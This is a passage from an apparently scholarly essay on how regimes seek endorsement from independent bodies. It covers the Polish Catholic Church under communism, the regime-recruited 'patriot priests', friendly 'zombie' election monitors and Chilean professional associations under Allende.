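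The government wanted the Church's public endorsement as well as its obedience. Within weeks it expected priests to sign and campaign for the Stockholm Peace Appeal, a petition against atomic weapons. The bishops issued a short statement of approval, and officials complained about its brevity and tone. Officials also dismissed about 500 priests from teaching posts for refusing to sign. The number of Catholic publications fell from 516 in 1947 to 45 in 1953. In September 1953 the government removed the primate, Wyszyński, from office and sent him to a monastery, and that December the bishops took an oath of loyalty. The government now had its endorsement, but Polish Catholics can have learned very little from the oath about what the bishops thought, because the bishops had just seen their primate punished for holding back.

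Reformers in the party ended the worst of the persecution in 1956, and Wyszyński returned to Warsaw. An informal truce followed. According to CHNM's *Catholic Church in Poland*, an overview by the historian Brian Porter, the clergy were to keep out of politics and recognise the legitimacy of communist rule. The bishops had avoided recognising its legitimacy in 1950. The church gained freedoms that no other church in the Soviet bloc had, including control over the training of priests.

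Grzymala-Busse and Slater find that the party granted the church privileges during the crises of 1956, 1970 and 1976, then cut them back once it no longer needed help calming the public. These reversals benefited the party in the short run, but each crisis reminded Poles that their rulers could not manage without the bishops. Greif and Rubin's theory predicts this drawback for a ruler who keeps asking a legitimator for help.

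### A Polish pope, the strikes and martial law

In October 1978 Karol Wojtyła, the archbishop of Kraków, became Pope John Paul II. The Polish government had removed a primate before, but it had no such power over a pope. According to *Diplomatic Relations between Poland and the Holy See and the Vatican's Ostpolitik*, his election also settled an open quarrel between the primate, Wyszyński, and the Vatican's diplomats over their policy of seeking agreements with communist states.

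John Paul II spent eight days in Poland in June 1979. CHNM estimates that thirteen million people, a third of the population, attended at least one of his public events. Adam Michnik, a leading dissident who was not a Catholic, later recalled feeling no separation from the priest kneeling beside him. People who had thought of themselves as a scattered minority could now see how many they were, which is the kind of common knowledge Chwe describes. Porter treats the visit as the foundation of the trade union Solidarity, which arose a year later. That is plausible but hard to test, because Polish workers had also rebelled in 1970 and 1976 without a papal visit.

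When the Gdańsk shipyard workers struck in August 1980, they fixed a cross, a picture of the Virgin Mary and a photograph of the Pope to the gates. Wyszyński was wary of the strike. In a sermon at the shrine of Częstochowa on 26 August, he appealed for calm and warned that long strikes could do damage. State television broadcast an edited version. The strikers stayed out, and five days later the government conceded their right to an independent union, which eventually had about ten million members. The strikers looked to the church to confirm that their cause was just, but they did not let even the most respected churchman in Poland decide their tactics.

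Wyszyński died in May 1981 and Józef Glemp succeeded him. On 13 December General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led both the party and the government, imposed martial law, suspended Solidarity and interned thousands of people. Glemp preached that day in a Jesuit church in Warsaw. Luxmoore's *The Polish Church under Martial Law* prints a long extract, in which Glemp said that the authorities considered martial law a lesser evil and that the man in the street would submit to it if he assumed they were right. He promised to plead, on his knees if necessary, that Poles should not fight Poles. He did not mention Solidarity or condemn Jaruzelski.

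State radio broadcast the primate's sermon repeatedly over the next two days, though within weeks many actors were refusing to appear on state television. Glemp had called the new situation an evil and attributed the argument about the lesser evil to the authorities. He had not said that Jaruzelski had a right to rule. But the government mainly needed people to stay at home that week, and a plea for calm served that purpose as well as an endorsement would have. In Granovetter's terms, the sermon raised people's thresholds for joining a protest, and it could do so because Glemp was independent of the government.

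According to Luxmoore, Glemp was cautious because he feared a Soviet invasion, believed that party hardliners were waiting to replace Jaruzelski, and expected martial law to be short. Other bishops soon spoke more firmly. Within a week the bishops' Main Council called martial law "a blow struck against society's expectations and hopes" and demanded the release of the internees. Glemp himself protested when the government made state employees renounce Solidarity on oath. By early February 1982, church sources had counted more than 200,000 dismissals of employees who refused. Later that month the full bishops' conference declared that any settlement must include Solidarity, but advised Poles against a policy of "all or nothing".

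The government treated the church more gently than everyone else. It banned other public gatherings but left the churches open, and by the spring more new churches were under construction than at any time since the war. Luxmoore argues that the government was lenient because it needed help keeping the country calm. Many Poles drew the same conclusion, and some suspected that the bishops were protecting their own institution.

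### How the pope changed the bishops' course

In September 1983 Glemp said, "We must abandon the word 'Solidarity'". Hlebowicz's *From Pilgrimage to Pilgrimage* explains that he thought the union had failed and wanted to build a national agreement on other organisations, with the bishops as patrons. Not every bishop agreed, and a year earlier Ignacy Tokarczuk, the bishop of Przemyśl, had told more than 300,000 pilgrims that the nation's interest required Solidarity's return. The primate's caution had given the government a way to discredit Tokarczuk. According to Jedynak's *The Position of the Episcopate of the Catholic Church in Poland* (2023), the authorities replied that he was out of step with the official statements of his own bishops' conference.

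Some parish priests took greater risks. Father Jerzy Popiełuszko, a chaplain to Solidarity in Warsaw, preached openly against the regime until secret police officers murdered him in October 1984. CHNM notes that the bishops had repeatedly urged the clergy not to speak out in this way, yet the murder strengthened the link between Catholicism and the opposition. It also showed that a priest could be killed for supporting Solidarity, which made the support of those who continued more convincing. Their courage probably improved the reputation of the church as a whole.

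A secret almanac that the security service compiled in March 1988 gives some idea of how divided those leaders were. Of 98 bishops, the officers listed 25 as favourable to Solidarity, 5 as hostile and 23 as indifferent, and could not establish the views of the other 45. Jedynak adds the last three groups together and concludes that about 74% showed no support for the movement. That overstates what the officers knew, because a prudent bishop who sympathised with an illegal union would have hidden his views from them. Even so, the figures do not fit the idea of a church united in resistance. In 1987 the Interior Ministry described the church as "objectively an immediate allied force of the authorities".

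The party still hoped to make this alliance public. In October 1986 three senior officials and three prominent Catholic laymen spent three and a half hours discussing a Social Consultative Council that would include Catholics. The record of the conversation, *Promemoria for H.E. rev. Abp. Bronislaw Dabrowski* (Wilson Center Digital Archive), lists greater trust as one of the council's aims. That year the bishops twice asked for independent associations, without naming Solidarity.

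The government tried to keep Gdańsk out of John Paul II's third visit to Poland, but on 12 June 1987 he said Mass there for working people. He told them that no struggle could be stronger than solidarity, a word they would also have heard as the name of the opposition movement. A month before the visit, only 23% of respondents in an opinion poll had expected it to strengthen the opposition. A few days after it, the security service reported that the Pope had strengthened the opposition and had particularly helped Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa. Mieczysław Rakowski, soon to be prime minister, wrote that the victory belonged to the Pope and the church.

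After the visit the bishops stopped looking for a substitute for Solidarity. They stayed out of the government's referendum on reform that November, and Glemp refused Jaruzelski's invitations to take part in reforms that bypassed the union. *Kościół katolicki w latach przełomu (1987–1989)*, a Polish study of these years, also finds that the bishops kept turning down such plans. These refusals were probably the most effective thing they did. As long as Glemp seemed willing to act as the state's partner, Jaruzelski could hope for a national agreement without Wałęsa. Once the bishops declined, he had no alternative to Wałęsa with a comparable following.

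### Witness and guarantor at the Round Table

A wave of strikes in 1988 pushed the government to negotiate with the opposition. Talks began on 31 August and led to the formal Round Table of early 1989. Churchmen attended all the important meetings. Stachowiak, in *Przełomowe lata 1988-1989 w polityce pamięci Kościoła katolickiego w Polsce*, names three who sat in on the innermost meetings and had the confidence of both sides: Bishop Tadeusz Gocłowski, Father Bronisław Dembowski and Father Alojzy Orszulik.

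Both sides had reasons to want clergy at the talks. Wałęsa's advisers were negotiating with the men who had interned them, and radicals in the opposition were ready to call this treason. The historians Antoni Dudek and Ryszard Gryz, quoted by Hlebowicz, compare the clergy's presence to an insurance policy against that accusation. The communists were about to give up part of their power in exchange for promises from the opposition, and they wanted the bishops to guarantee that it would keep its promises.

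No court could enforce the bargain, so much depended on whether the parties later agreed about what they had said. Gocłowski called himself and Orszulik witnesses, and recalled that they kept silent unless someone's account of an earlier arrangement differed from theirs. According to Kunicki (2006), in *Zwischen Anpassung, Widerstand und Dialog*, when talks stalled, negotiators often turned to the bishops, who gave them a neutral place to discuss their differences informally.

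The church could do little when one side broke a promise that the church had guaranteed. World History Commons' *The Catholic Church's role in the Roundtable Talks* includes a letter about this problem from the Solidarity activist Andrzej Stelmachowski to Glemp, dated 24 October 1988. Church representatives had guaranteed that workers dismissed for striking that August would get their jobs back. Employers on the Baltic coast had complied, but 114 miners in Silesia and two people in the town of Stalowa Wola were still out of work, and the censors had confiscated a communiqué on the subject. The church could punish a broken promise only by telling people about it, and the party still controlled the newspapers, though not the pulpits.

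The bishops described themselves as neutral. CHNM calls this slightly disingenuous, since everyone knew they sympathised with Solidarity. The bishops also had their own interests. On 17 May 1989, during the campaign for the election agreed at the Round Table, parliament gave the church legal personality, the right to run radio and television stations, and a basis for recovering confiscated property. The party leaders believed that the church would stay neutral in the election in return.

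### The election of June 1989

The agreement reserved 65% of the seats in the lower house for the party and its allies. The opposition could compete for the rest, and for all 100 seats in a new Senate. The bishops stressed the importance of the vote and did little to restrain their priests. Priests used Mass to announce the formation of Solidarity's local committees, helped collect signatures and money, and lent their halls for meetings. Activists often had no chance of becoming candidates if the parish priest disliked them.

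In a report of 11 May, which Hlebowicz quotes, the security service listed 116 religious buildings in Warsaw and 128 in the capital's province, and estimated that opposition candidates' supporters were using about 70% of them for the campaign. The officers were hardly impartial, and they may have counted a poster on a parish noticeboard the same as a rally. But their estimate suggests that the opposition could use a network that no new political movement could have built in a few weeks. Stanisław Ciosek, one of the party's negotiators, reminded the bishops that their neutrality had been part of the contract and threatened "very sad consequences", but many priests kept helping the campaign.

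Solidarity eventually won 99 of the 100 Senate seats. The 35 candidates on the party's national list, many of them leading figures of the regime, had no opponents, but voters could cross out their names. Only two of the 35 were elected, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of the Central Committee Secretariat Meeting* (1989).

The leaders of the communist Polish United Workers' Party (PZPR) met the next day. According to the minutes (PZPR, 1989), Jaruzelski opened by telling them, "The Church is the major culprit". Ciosek said that they had trusted the church and that its men had "turned out to be Jesuits". Regional officials had reported that priests were urging people on election day to vote for Solidarity.

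Other speakers gave reasons to doubt that the priests had decided the result. Party members had crossed out their own leaders on the ballot. Jerzy Urban, for years the government's spokesman, cited the results from Ulan Bator, Pyongyang and Tirana as evidence that part of the party and state apparatus had voted for Solidarity. Polish parish priests can have had little influence on voters there. Ciosek himself admitted that the guilt was "on our side". The clergy probably did more to get Solidarity's candidates onto the ballot and into public view than to change opinions of the party. Although Jaruzelski was angry, he ended the meeting by proposing private talks with the church.

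### Did the church bring communism down or prolong it?

One view is that the church resisted communism. George Weigel, the Pope's biographer, subtitled his 1992 history *The Final Revolution* *The Resistance Church and the Collapse of Communism*. In *The myth vs. the historical record* (2026), he recalls that the book criticised the Vatican's earlier strategy of accommodation. The opposite view is that the bishops, by talking to the authorities for decades, legitimised them, calmed their opponents and finally secured party officials a comfortable exit. Hlebowicz calls both views myths. Jocher (2015) concludes in *The political role of the Catholic Church in Poland under Martial Law* that the church both stabilised the regime and resisted it.

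The case that the church helped liberate Poland is strongest for the parishes and the pope. Parishes sheltered Solidarity when it was illegal, and John Paul II kept using its name in public when the primate wanted to drop it. The case is weaker for the Polish bishops, and weaker still as an explanation of why the regime gave way when it did. The talks of 1988 followed strikes that the bishops had not called. Historians also point to causes outside the church, such as the failure of the Soviet economic system and the cost of the arms race with the United States.

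Glemp's conduct from 1983 to early 1987 is better evidence that the church prolonged communism than his sermon of December 1981, which critics usually cite. In 1981 Jaruzelski had a loyal army and Soviet backing, and could survive without much legitimacy. A call to resist would more likely have led to more deaths than to his removal. By 1983 the danger of bloodshed had receded, but Glemp went on offering the authorities a settlement that excluded Solidarity, the union that most obviously represented their opponents.

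The communists would probably never have accepted a more combative church as guarantor in 1989, but Glemp can hardly take credit for planning this, since he had not meant to preserve a role for Solidarity in the negotiations. The historian Rafał Łatka, whom Hlebowicz cites, argues that in this role the church helped make the change peaceful but also helped cover up the communists' crimes, because it did not clearly hold them responsible. Some of the victims were its own clergy. Two priests connected with the opposition died in suspicious circumstances in January 1989, and a third died that July.

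### The fall in approval after 1989

Surveys by CBOS, the Polish Public Opinion Research Centre, showed approval of the church's activities rising from 1987. In November 1989, almost 90% of respondents said the church served society well and acted in its best interests. By the end of 1992, only 46% considered its activities desirable.

In those three years the bishops tried to use their standing to shape policy. They asked for religious lessons in state schools in May 1990, and the prime minister, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, agreed almost at once. They argued against writing the separation of church and state into the new constitution. In January 1991 they backed a bill to ban most abortions and had parish priests urge churchgoers to write to parliament in support of it. Almost 60% of Poles wanted the law to permit abortion, and the bishops opposed a referendum. Several bishops also supported political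 parties.

Hlebowicz adds an economic cause. In the 1980s priests had defended the right to strike. In March 1990, with prices and unemployment rising, the bishops endorsed the new government's market reforms, and in one instruction they described strikes and demonstrations as "very dangerous and harmful". Workers who had expected the church to support them again saw it support the government instead.

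Between 69% and 76% of Poles favoured religious lessons in schools, so disagreement with the bishops' policies does not fully explain the fall in approval. Many may have objected to how the bishops got the lessons, through a quiet agreement with a prime minister who hoped for their help in the presidential election. The bishops had seemed to speak for the whole nation under communism, but they now looked like a powerful lobby, and each success reinforced that impression. Approval would surely have fallen somewhat anyway, since hardly any institution could stay at 90% once the enemy that had united its supporters was gone.

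Most Poles had not turned against the church itself either. Grzymala-Busse and Slater report that over 80% expressed "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in it in the early 1990s, a share that later declined gradually towards 60%. People can stop approving of what an institution is currently doing much faster than they lose confidence in the institution.

### The Polish and Philippine churches compared

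Nearly 80% of respondents in both Poland and the Philippines have said that being Catholic is important to being truly Polish or Filipino. Grzymala-Busse and Slater argue that the two churches reached this position by different routes, and they call the Polish one "fusion by struggle". A strong and hostile communist state took over the schools, hospitals and charities through which a church normally makes itself useful. This left the bishops with a mainly symbolic role as defenders of the nation against a government that many Poles regarded as foreign.

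The story that Poles and their church had always stood together was partly an invention, though communist persecution made it much easier to believe. Before the Second World War, less than two-thirds of the population was both ethnically Polish and Catholic, and during the nineteenth-century partitions the church had often sided with the Prussian or Austrian authorities.

In the Philippines, the church had been the main arm of Spanish colonial government for over three centuries. It kept its standing afterwards through what Grzymala-Busse and Slater call "fusion by substitution". The state was too weak to provide much schooling or health care, so the church did, and ordinary people depended on it whoever was in power. Marcos tried to build a stronger state. For a few years the bishops' conflict with him resembled the Polish one, but the authority they already had when it began had not come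 from opposing governments.

This difference may help explain what happened to the two churches after their victories. The Polish bishops had earned much of their authority in a struggle that ended in 1989, while the Philippine church went on running schools and clinics, and public confidence in it stayed exceptionally high. Even so, the Philippine church suffered political defeats in 2012 and 2022. Grzymala-Busse and Slater find that more than 70% of people in both countries do not want the church to influence votes, governments or policy.

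## Endorsers created by the regime: "patriot priests" and friendly election monitors

While Poland's communist government was negotiating the 1950 accord with the bishops, it was also recruiting priests to support it. The Catholic Herald (2026) places these "patriot priests" in a tradition of government-backed clergy that includes those of the French Revolution and the "Living Church" of 1920s Russia. Such clergy appeal to rulers because they owe their position to the government and are unlikely to demand a say in policy. But if Greif and Rubin are right, their endorsement should persuade nobody, because people know the priests could not have refused to give it. Poland is a good place to check this because the government recruited many more priests in some provinces than in others.

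### How the government recruited priests

In July 1949 Pope Pius XII excommunicated the members of all communist parties. The next month Stalin advised Poland's president, Bolesław Bierut, to split the clergy. Wrona (2020), in *The Activities of the So-Called Patriot Priests and Catholics Collaborating with Communists*, follows the campaign in the eastern province of Lublin. Party activists there questioned 347 priests on 8 and 9 August and wanted each to promise not to announce the excommunication. They judged 111 priests in the province to be favourable or undecided, mostly from poor village parishes.

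Officials fined uncooperative priests and turned down their requests. The security police interrogated some and threatened to expose others for drinking, gambling or breaking their vow of celibacy. Cooperative priests got financial help and permission to teach religion in schools. One priest said after his first convention of "progressive" priests that he would go to all of them, because the authorities would then respect him and give him whatever he and his church needed.

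The police also looked for priests who had quarrelled with their bishops or survived Nazi prisons and camps. According to *Authoritarian Institutional Infiltration* (Nalepa and Pop-Eleches, 2019), the police expected the survivors to be grateful to the communists as liberators, although American troops had freed many of the Lublin priests. Wrona suspects that survivors often had what psychologists now call post-traumatic stress disorder, and that this made them easier to manipulate.

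Many of these men joined through a veterans' union, the Society of Fighters for Freedom and Democracy. Of the 45 priests who attended its founding congress in September 1949, 16 were informants for the security ministry. The union set up a Priests' Commission in January 1950. Kolasa (2025), in *„Księża patrioci” jako narzędzie służące do walki z Kościołem katolickim*, describes the instructions its members in Poznań province received for winning over colleagues. They were to visit other priests, attend their anniversaries and praise their parish work before turning to politics. They could offer to arrange a tax reduction, building materials for the church or a stay in a sanatorium. They were also to charge parishioners low fees, help them with the harvest and recommend collective farms from the pulpit.

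The government seized the charity Caritas on 23 January 1950 on invented charges of financial abuse at its Wrocław branch. It put the charity under associates of Bolesław Piasecki and later under priests from the Commission. Piasecki led PAX, a lay Catholic association that supported the government. According to Time's *Cardinal & the Commissar*, PAX had a monopoly on religious publishing and the sale of religious articles, and Piasecki bought a villa and a Jaguar with the profits. Catholics who wanted a prayer book or help from Caritas therefore had to deal with the government's supporters. Few seem to have followed their political advice, since Time judged PAX "utterly discredited".

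### The church's response and the number of recruits

Wyszyński condemned the movement, and church superiors forbade priests to take part in anything the Commission organised. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches still describe the Polish bishops as cautious for fear of reprisals and the Vatican as much more decisive. By November 1951 the Pope had excommunicated two of the movement's leaders. He then excommunicated contributors to its periodicals, and when they began to write anonymously, he excommunicated the whole editorial board. The priests started a new periodical, and he excommunicated them again. He ignored the third periodical, apparently to avoid the embarrassment of another ineffective penalty.

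Catholics could at least learn from the excommunications which priests their church disowned. The priests had called themselves patriots, but Wrona reports that other clergy and the faithful used the name ironically.

Estimates of how many priests joined differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Source | Place and date | Who counts as a patriot priest | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
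| Time | Poland, early 1950s | Members of the group | 200 to 300 at most |
| Nalepa and Pop-Eleches | Poland, the government's plan | Sympathisers it hoped to have among the clergy | about 1,000 (10%) |
| Kolasa | Poznań province, April 1953 | Formal members of the Commission | 47 of 983 (5%) |
| Kolasa | Poznań province, around the end of 1954 | Formal members, then sympathisers | 53 and 77 |
| Wrona | Lublin province, 1950–56 | Members of several pro-government organisations | nearly 10% |
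| Nalepa and Pop-Eleches | Poland, 1961 | Priests whom officials thought sympathetic | about 8% |

If 1,000 priests were 10% of the clergy, Time's figure would be only 2% or 3%. That looks too low, since 5% of the priests in Poznań were formal members, and the same rate nationwide would give about 500. The higher figures include sympathisers, most of whom Kolasa thinks were probably passive. The 10% figure began as the government's target, but Nalepa and Pop-Eleches also give it as the share at the movement's height, so later accounts may have reported the target as a result.

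The authorities closed the Commission in the summer of 1955 because it had neither weakened the bishops nor gained much influence over other priests. It had clearly failed as a national project, and the church it was supposed to undermine had almost universal approval in 1989.

### Weaker opposition among churchgoers in some provinces

The campaign may have had more success locally. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches's *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations* (*Journal of Politics*, 2022) compares 49 Polish provinces. It uses historians' accounts to calculate the patriot priests' share of the clergy in each province, and records which dioceses had been under a bishop or administrator allied with the government. The detailed figures are in their 2019 draft.

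The government had recruited patriot priests most successfully in the north and west, on land that Poland gained from Germany in 1945. The authorities had expelled about 3.5 million Germans, and in many districts newcomers made up over 90% of the population. The Vatican refused to appoint Polish bishops there, so the communists chose their own administrators. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches built an index of the church's vulnerability based on whether an area lacked a bishop after the war, how many of its people were migrants, and how few years it had spent in an independent Polish state between 1795 and 1939. The predicted share of patriot priests was about two standard deviations higher in a province at the 90th percentile of the index than in one at the 10th. Industry, schooling and the old borders between the Russian, Prussian and Habsburg empires explained much less.

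Nalepa and Pop-Eleches measured the effects using seven surveys conducted between June 1985 and January 1989 by CBOS, the polling centre. The government had founded CBOS after the rise of Solidarity, when it realised that secret police reports had not prepared it for popular unrest. The researchers subtracted each person's support for the opposition from their support for the party and put the result on a scale from 0 (complete support for the opposition) to 1 (complete support for the party). The average was 0.53 and the standard deviation 0.24.

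Regular churchgoers were generally more hostile to the party than people who never went to church. This gap was about a third of a standard deviation (roughly 0.08 on the scale) smaller in heavily infiltrated provinces (the 90th percentile) than in lightly infiltrated ones (the 10th). It was about half a standard deviation smaller in the most infiltrated province than in the least. Whether a government ally had run the diocese mattered less, and that result fell just short of statistical significance. Infiltration had no detectable effect on how often people went to church, or on how strongly churchgoing was linked to trust in the church.

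The effect was also clearest among older people, those born before 1950, who could have taken their first communion by 1956, while the campaign was still recent. Among younger people, the effect of patriot priests was small and uncertain, and the effect of friendly bishops disappeared. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches conclude that a short campaign had a lasting effect on those who lived through it.

The researchers considered other explanations. The results held when they counted only migrants from the lands Poland had lost to the Soviet Union, who had little choice about moving. This suggests that the results did not arise simply because the settlers were less traditional to begin with. The old imperial borders did not produce the expected pattern, and churchgoing had much the same political effect in towns as in villages.

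The effect of the priests is harder to separate from that of the upheaval that made them easy to recruit. Newcomers in a resettled parish did not know one another well and had reason to avoid talking politics after Mass, whoever the priest was. When Nalepa and Pop-Eleches tested vulnerability to infiltration instead of infiltration itself, they found an effect in the same direction, but it was only marginally significant. The age comparison does not settle the matter, because younger people had grown up among their neighbours and would have felt the upheaval less. The priests probably contributed something, but 49 provinces is a small sample for measuring how much.

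### Whether the priests needed to be secret

Nalepa and Pop-Eleches infer that most churchgoers did not know who the infiltrators were, because people who knew would have trusted the church less or stopped attending. The published article's abstract accordingly calls the infiltrators "secret agents".

This does not fit well with the history of the movement. Its priests held congresses, elected committees and distributed 8,000 copies of one of their periodicals, *The Priest's Voice*. Wrona treats public support for the system as part of what made someone a patriot priest. Some activities, such as informing for the police, were certainly secret, and a villager might not have known that the local priest sat on a committee in Poznań. But anyone who followed church affairs knew who many of the patriot priests were.

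Attendance and trust might have held up even if everybody had known. Catholics have a duty to attend Mass, and many had only one church nearby. The survey measured trust in the Catholic church as a whole, thirty years later and under a Polish pope, so people could admire that church and still remember a bad parish priest. Government-backed bishops, whose loyalties were more visible, had a weaker effect, which gives the secrecy theory some support. However, most Catholics heard their parish priest every week and their bishop rarely, which could also explain the weaker effect.

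A simpler explanation is that a patriot priest did not preach against the government. Whether or not his parishioners knew why, they heard no condemnation from him, so they had less reason to turn against the government, even if his praise meant nothing to them. The voter in the earlier example is in the same position when the bishops stay silent. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches suggest that other priests may have softened their sermons too, because they expected spies in the pews.

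If this explanation is right, the patriot priests could have made some parishes less useful to the opposition even if they failed to make communism legitimate. Better evidence would come from comparing parishes where everyone knew the priest's politics with parishes where only the police files reveal them. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches also argue that scaling back the campaign contributed to the fall of communism three decades later. That seems doubtful, because the authorities closed the Commission when it was achieving very little.

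### Election monitors that approve flawed elections

A government that holds elections can look for friendly endorsers abroad. More than 20 observer groups watched Azerbaijan's October 2013 election, in which President Ilham Aliyev won another term with an official 85% of the vote. Foreign Policy's *Vote of the Living Dead* described some of them as "zombie monitors", fake groups that praise flawed elections to drown out criticism from established monitors. *Zombies Ahead* (Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) defines a low-quality monitor as one that is neither willing nor able to report fraud.

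These monitors have become common. Sunn Bush and her colleagues collected data on 141 monitoring organisations and found low-quality ones at about 23% of national elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. By then they monitored about as many elections as the high-quality groups did. At Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), one of the high-quality groups, found no genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, called the same election open and free. Another regional group declared that the election had met the OSCE's standards.

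Russia is the main country behind such monitors, but a government that hosts them is not necessarily planning fraud. South Africa, a democracy, has invited observers from the Southern African Development Community, whom Sunn Bush and colleagues class as low-quality. Members of a regional organisation often host its observers as a matter of course.

Friendly monitors may be harder for voters to recognise than patriot priests were for Polish Catholics, because no authority can excommunicate a monitor. Many reputable groups signed a declaration of principles in 2005, but probably few voters have heard of it. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) cites research in Africa showing that few citizens know the names of particular observer groups. Some people also prefer a verdict from their own region. EGAP's *Election Observers and Perceptions of Electoral Credibility* describes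 an experiment with 1,107 Tunisians that varied the observers' identity. According to Morrison and colleagues, most Tunisians thought Arab League observers more credible than European ones, even though most League members are autocracies.

### Whether voters believe them

Morrison and colleagues studied 328 monitored elections between 1990 and 2012 in countries that were not liberal democracies. They counted protests, clashes and similar events in the month after each vote. For an otherwise average election with two monitoring groups, their model predicts about 12 such events if both groups condemn it, and about two if one condemns it and the other approves.

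The difference is large, but the monitors may not have caused all of it. A ruler who can arrange a friendly verdict may also be better at preventing protests, and monitors may disagree because an election was less obviously stolen. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the election, earlier unrest, censorship and repression, which deals with part of this problem. Their measure also includes sincere disagreements between competent monitors. Monitors disagreed in only 9% of the elections monitored by several groups, so the estimate depends on few cases.

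They also ran an experiment with 583 people in Turkey, recruited through Facebook in December 2022. Everyone read about an imaginary close election with two monitors, the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States. Some read that both monitors had condemned the election, and others read that the two had disagreed. The second group was more likely to think the election free and fair, and less likely to support protests. But only 14% of the sample supported the governing party, so the result mostly describes opposition voters. The researchers also chose at random which monitor approved, so the approval often came from the OSCE, which is not a zombie monitor.

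The results were different in Kenya. Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, asked roughly 1,000 Kenyans to judge an imaginary election in 2032. A critical report from the European Union or the African Union lowered their rating of the election by about two points on a 0–10 scale. Some then read that the government had pointed to a favourable report from the East African Community, a low-quality monitor. This made no difference on average, but it raised ratings among strong supporters of the president in the story and lowered them among opponents.

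These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. In Turkey approval took the place of a second criticism, while in Kenya it came on top of a single criticism that everyone had already read. Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that a reputable monitor condemns 90% of stolen elections and 10% of honest ones and approves the rest, while a zombie monitor approves everything. A voter who begins with a 50% suspicion of fraud would then reach these estimates:

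| What the monitors say | Voter's estimate of fraud |
|---|---|
| Two reputable monitors condemn the election | 99% |
| One reputable monitor condemns it, and there is no other | 90% |
| One condemns it, and another that is equally likely to be reputable or a zombie approves | 84% |
| One condemns it, and a known zombie approves | 90% |

The Turkish comparison, between the first and third rows, shows a difference of 15 points. The Kenyan comparison, between the second row and the third or fourth, shows a difference of 6 points or none. Kenyans also learned of the favourable report from a government defending its own victory, which gave them good reason to suspect it.

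### When a manufactured endorser works

An endorser created by the regime helps a ruler most when it replaces an independent critic. A patriot priest occupied a pulpit from which another priest might have criticised the government. Similarly, a government that invites only friendly monitors can avoid a damaging report, though the absence of independent monitors may make voters suspicious. A friendly endorser helps much less if the critic has already spoken to the same audience, as in Kenya.

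The listener's ignorance also matters, but it can be partial. A voter in the example lowers her estimate if she thinks the second monitor might be reputable, even though she is far from sure. Friendly monitors probably have more influence on distant audiences. Özkaraca and Pratt put 205 current and former American foreign policy officials through a simulated White House meeting about the Kenyan election. A critical report reduced their confidence in the election by 25 points out of 100. An attack by the Kenyan government on the observers' credibility restored about 8 points, and the East African Community's approval had a similar effect, but neither result reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The attack also made officials less willing to continue American aid, while the friendly report did not.

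A ruler also gains more by using these endorsers to create doubt than to win belief. When the verdict on an election is disputed, people are less sure what their neighbours think, so protesters have less of the common knowledge they need. Protests could shrink a great deal even if few people changed their minds about the election, which may be why Morrison and her colleagues found such a large difference in protests. Doubt is not enough for rulers who need people to defend them, pay taxes willingly or accept sacrifices, and there is little sign that the patriot priests gave them more than that.

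Manufactured endorsers depend on the reputation of the genuine ones they resemble. A zombie monitor can confuse voters only while voters believe that some monitors are honest. Practitioners whom Sunn Bush and her colleagues cite fear that the spread of friendly monitors will discredit election observation in general. An autocrat would then lose a source of praise, but might well accept that because the opposition would also lose the critics it relies on.

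## Chile: professional associations against Allende and against Pinochet

Independent bodies can also turn against an elected government. In Chile, associations of doctors, lawyers and engineers helped undermine Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president in 1970, and welcomed the military coup that overthrew him on 11 September 1973. In the 1980s several of the same associations opposed the dictatorship of General Augusto Pinochet, who had led the coup.

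Chile's professional associations, or *colegios*, had more power than most elsewhere. Lawyers had had one since 1925 and doctors since 1948. Professionals had to belong to their *colegio* to practise, and it could punish them for breaches of ethics even if they were government ministers. The Bar Association also nominated candidates for the Supreme Court. *Estado, contrarrevolución y autoritarismo en la trayectoria política de la clase media* (Casals 2018) finds that these associations kept out of open politics as long as governments consulted them.

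Allende, a doctor, had helped to found the Medical Association and had later been its president. The association congratulated him on his election, and the engineers' congress applauded his plan to nationalise copper. By mid-1972 this support had faded. Engineers complained that political appointees and workers were taking over management posts in nationalised firms. Doctors protested after peasants attacked a colleague in the south. Lawyers were angry that officials had stood by while a crowd burst into the courts at Melipilla to demand the release of peasants accused of seizing land.

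### The stoppage of October 1972

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against a plan for a state transport company in the remote region of Aysén. Shopkeepers and then the professions joined them. Many members of the Bar Association's council knew that a stoppage would be legally and ethically awkward for lawyers, who had official duties in the courts. But letters and telegrams poured in, and some provincial councils stopped work without waiting for the national council, which then followed, citing a breakdown of the rule of law. Doctors in Valparaíso, Santiago and Talca stopped on 22 October, together with nurses and dentists. The engineers' association stopped with the support of 75% of its members.

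In Chile, the Bar Association's members pushed their leaders to act, whereas in the Philippines a cardinal had asked his listeners to act. The association's declaration therefore partly reflected what many lawyers already thought. It still mattered to other people, who could now say that the country's lawyers considered the government lawless.

In a joint list of demands, the "Pliego de Chile", the strikers called for an end to nationalisations, respect for workplace hierarchies and a place for the associations in state planning. The government replied that these were political demands. According to the state newspaper La Nación (1972), Allende said that no ruler could give up constitutional powers under pressure. He relied on the rule that an elected president governs until the end of his term, while the lawyers argued that a president must obey the law. Most Chileans accepted both rules,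 so a legal verdict from a respected body could hurt him. The strike ended after he made some concessions and brought military commanders into his cabinet.

The professions were not unanimous, and some doctors worked through the strikes. Belmar and Sidel, who studied the strikes, conclude that their timing left little doubt that the motive was political. The left-wing press claimed that the United States was financing the strikers, and Casals notes that declassified documents later proved this. This funding does not show that any doctor or lawyer was insincere, but a strike is weaker evidence of the strikers' conviction if a foreign government is helping to pay for it.

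### How the coup's leaders used the professions

Left-wing members lost control of the associations in 1973. The opposition list won 92.3% of the vote among the engineers, and government supporters did not stand in the doctors' and lawyers' elections. When truck owners struck again in July, the Medical Association's national leaders hesitated, so an assembly of doctors censured them and elected a so-called "war board". Many associations demanded Allende's resignation. On 3 September, at a congress in Concepción, these associations and other middle-class organisations openly asked the armed forces to intervene.

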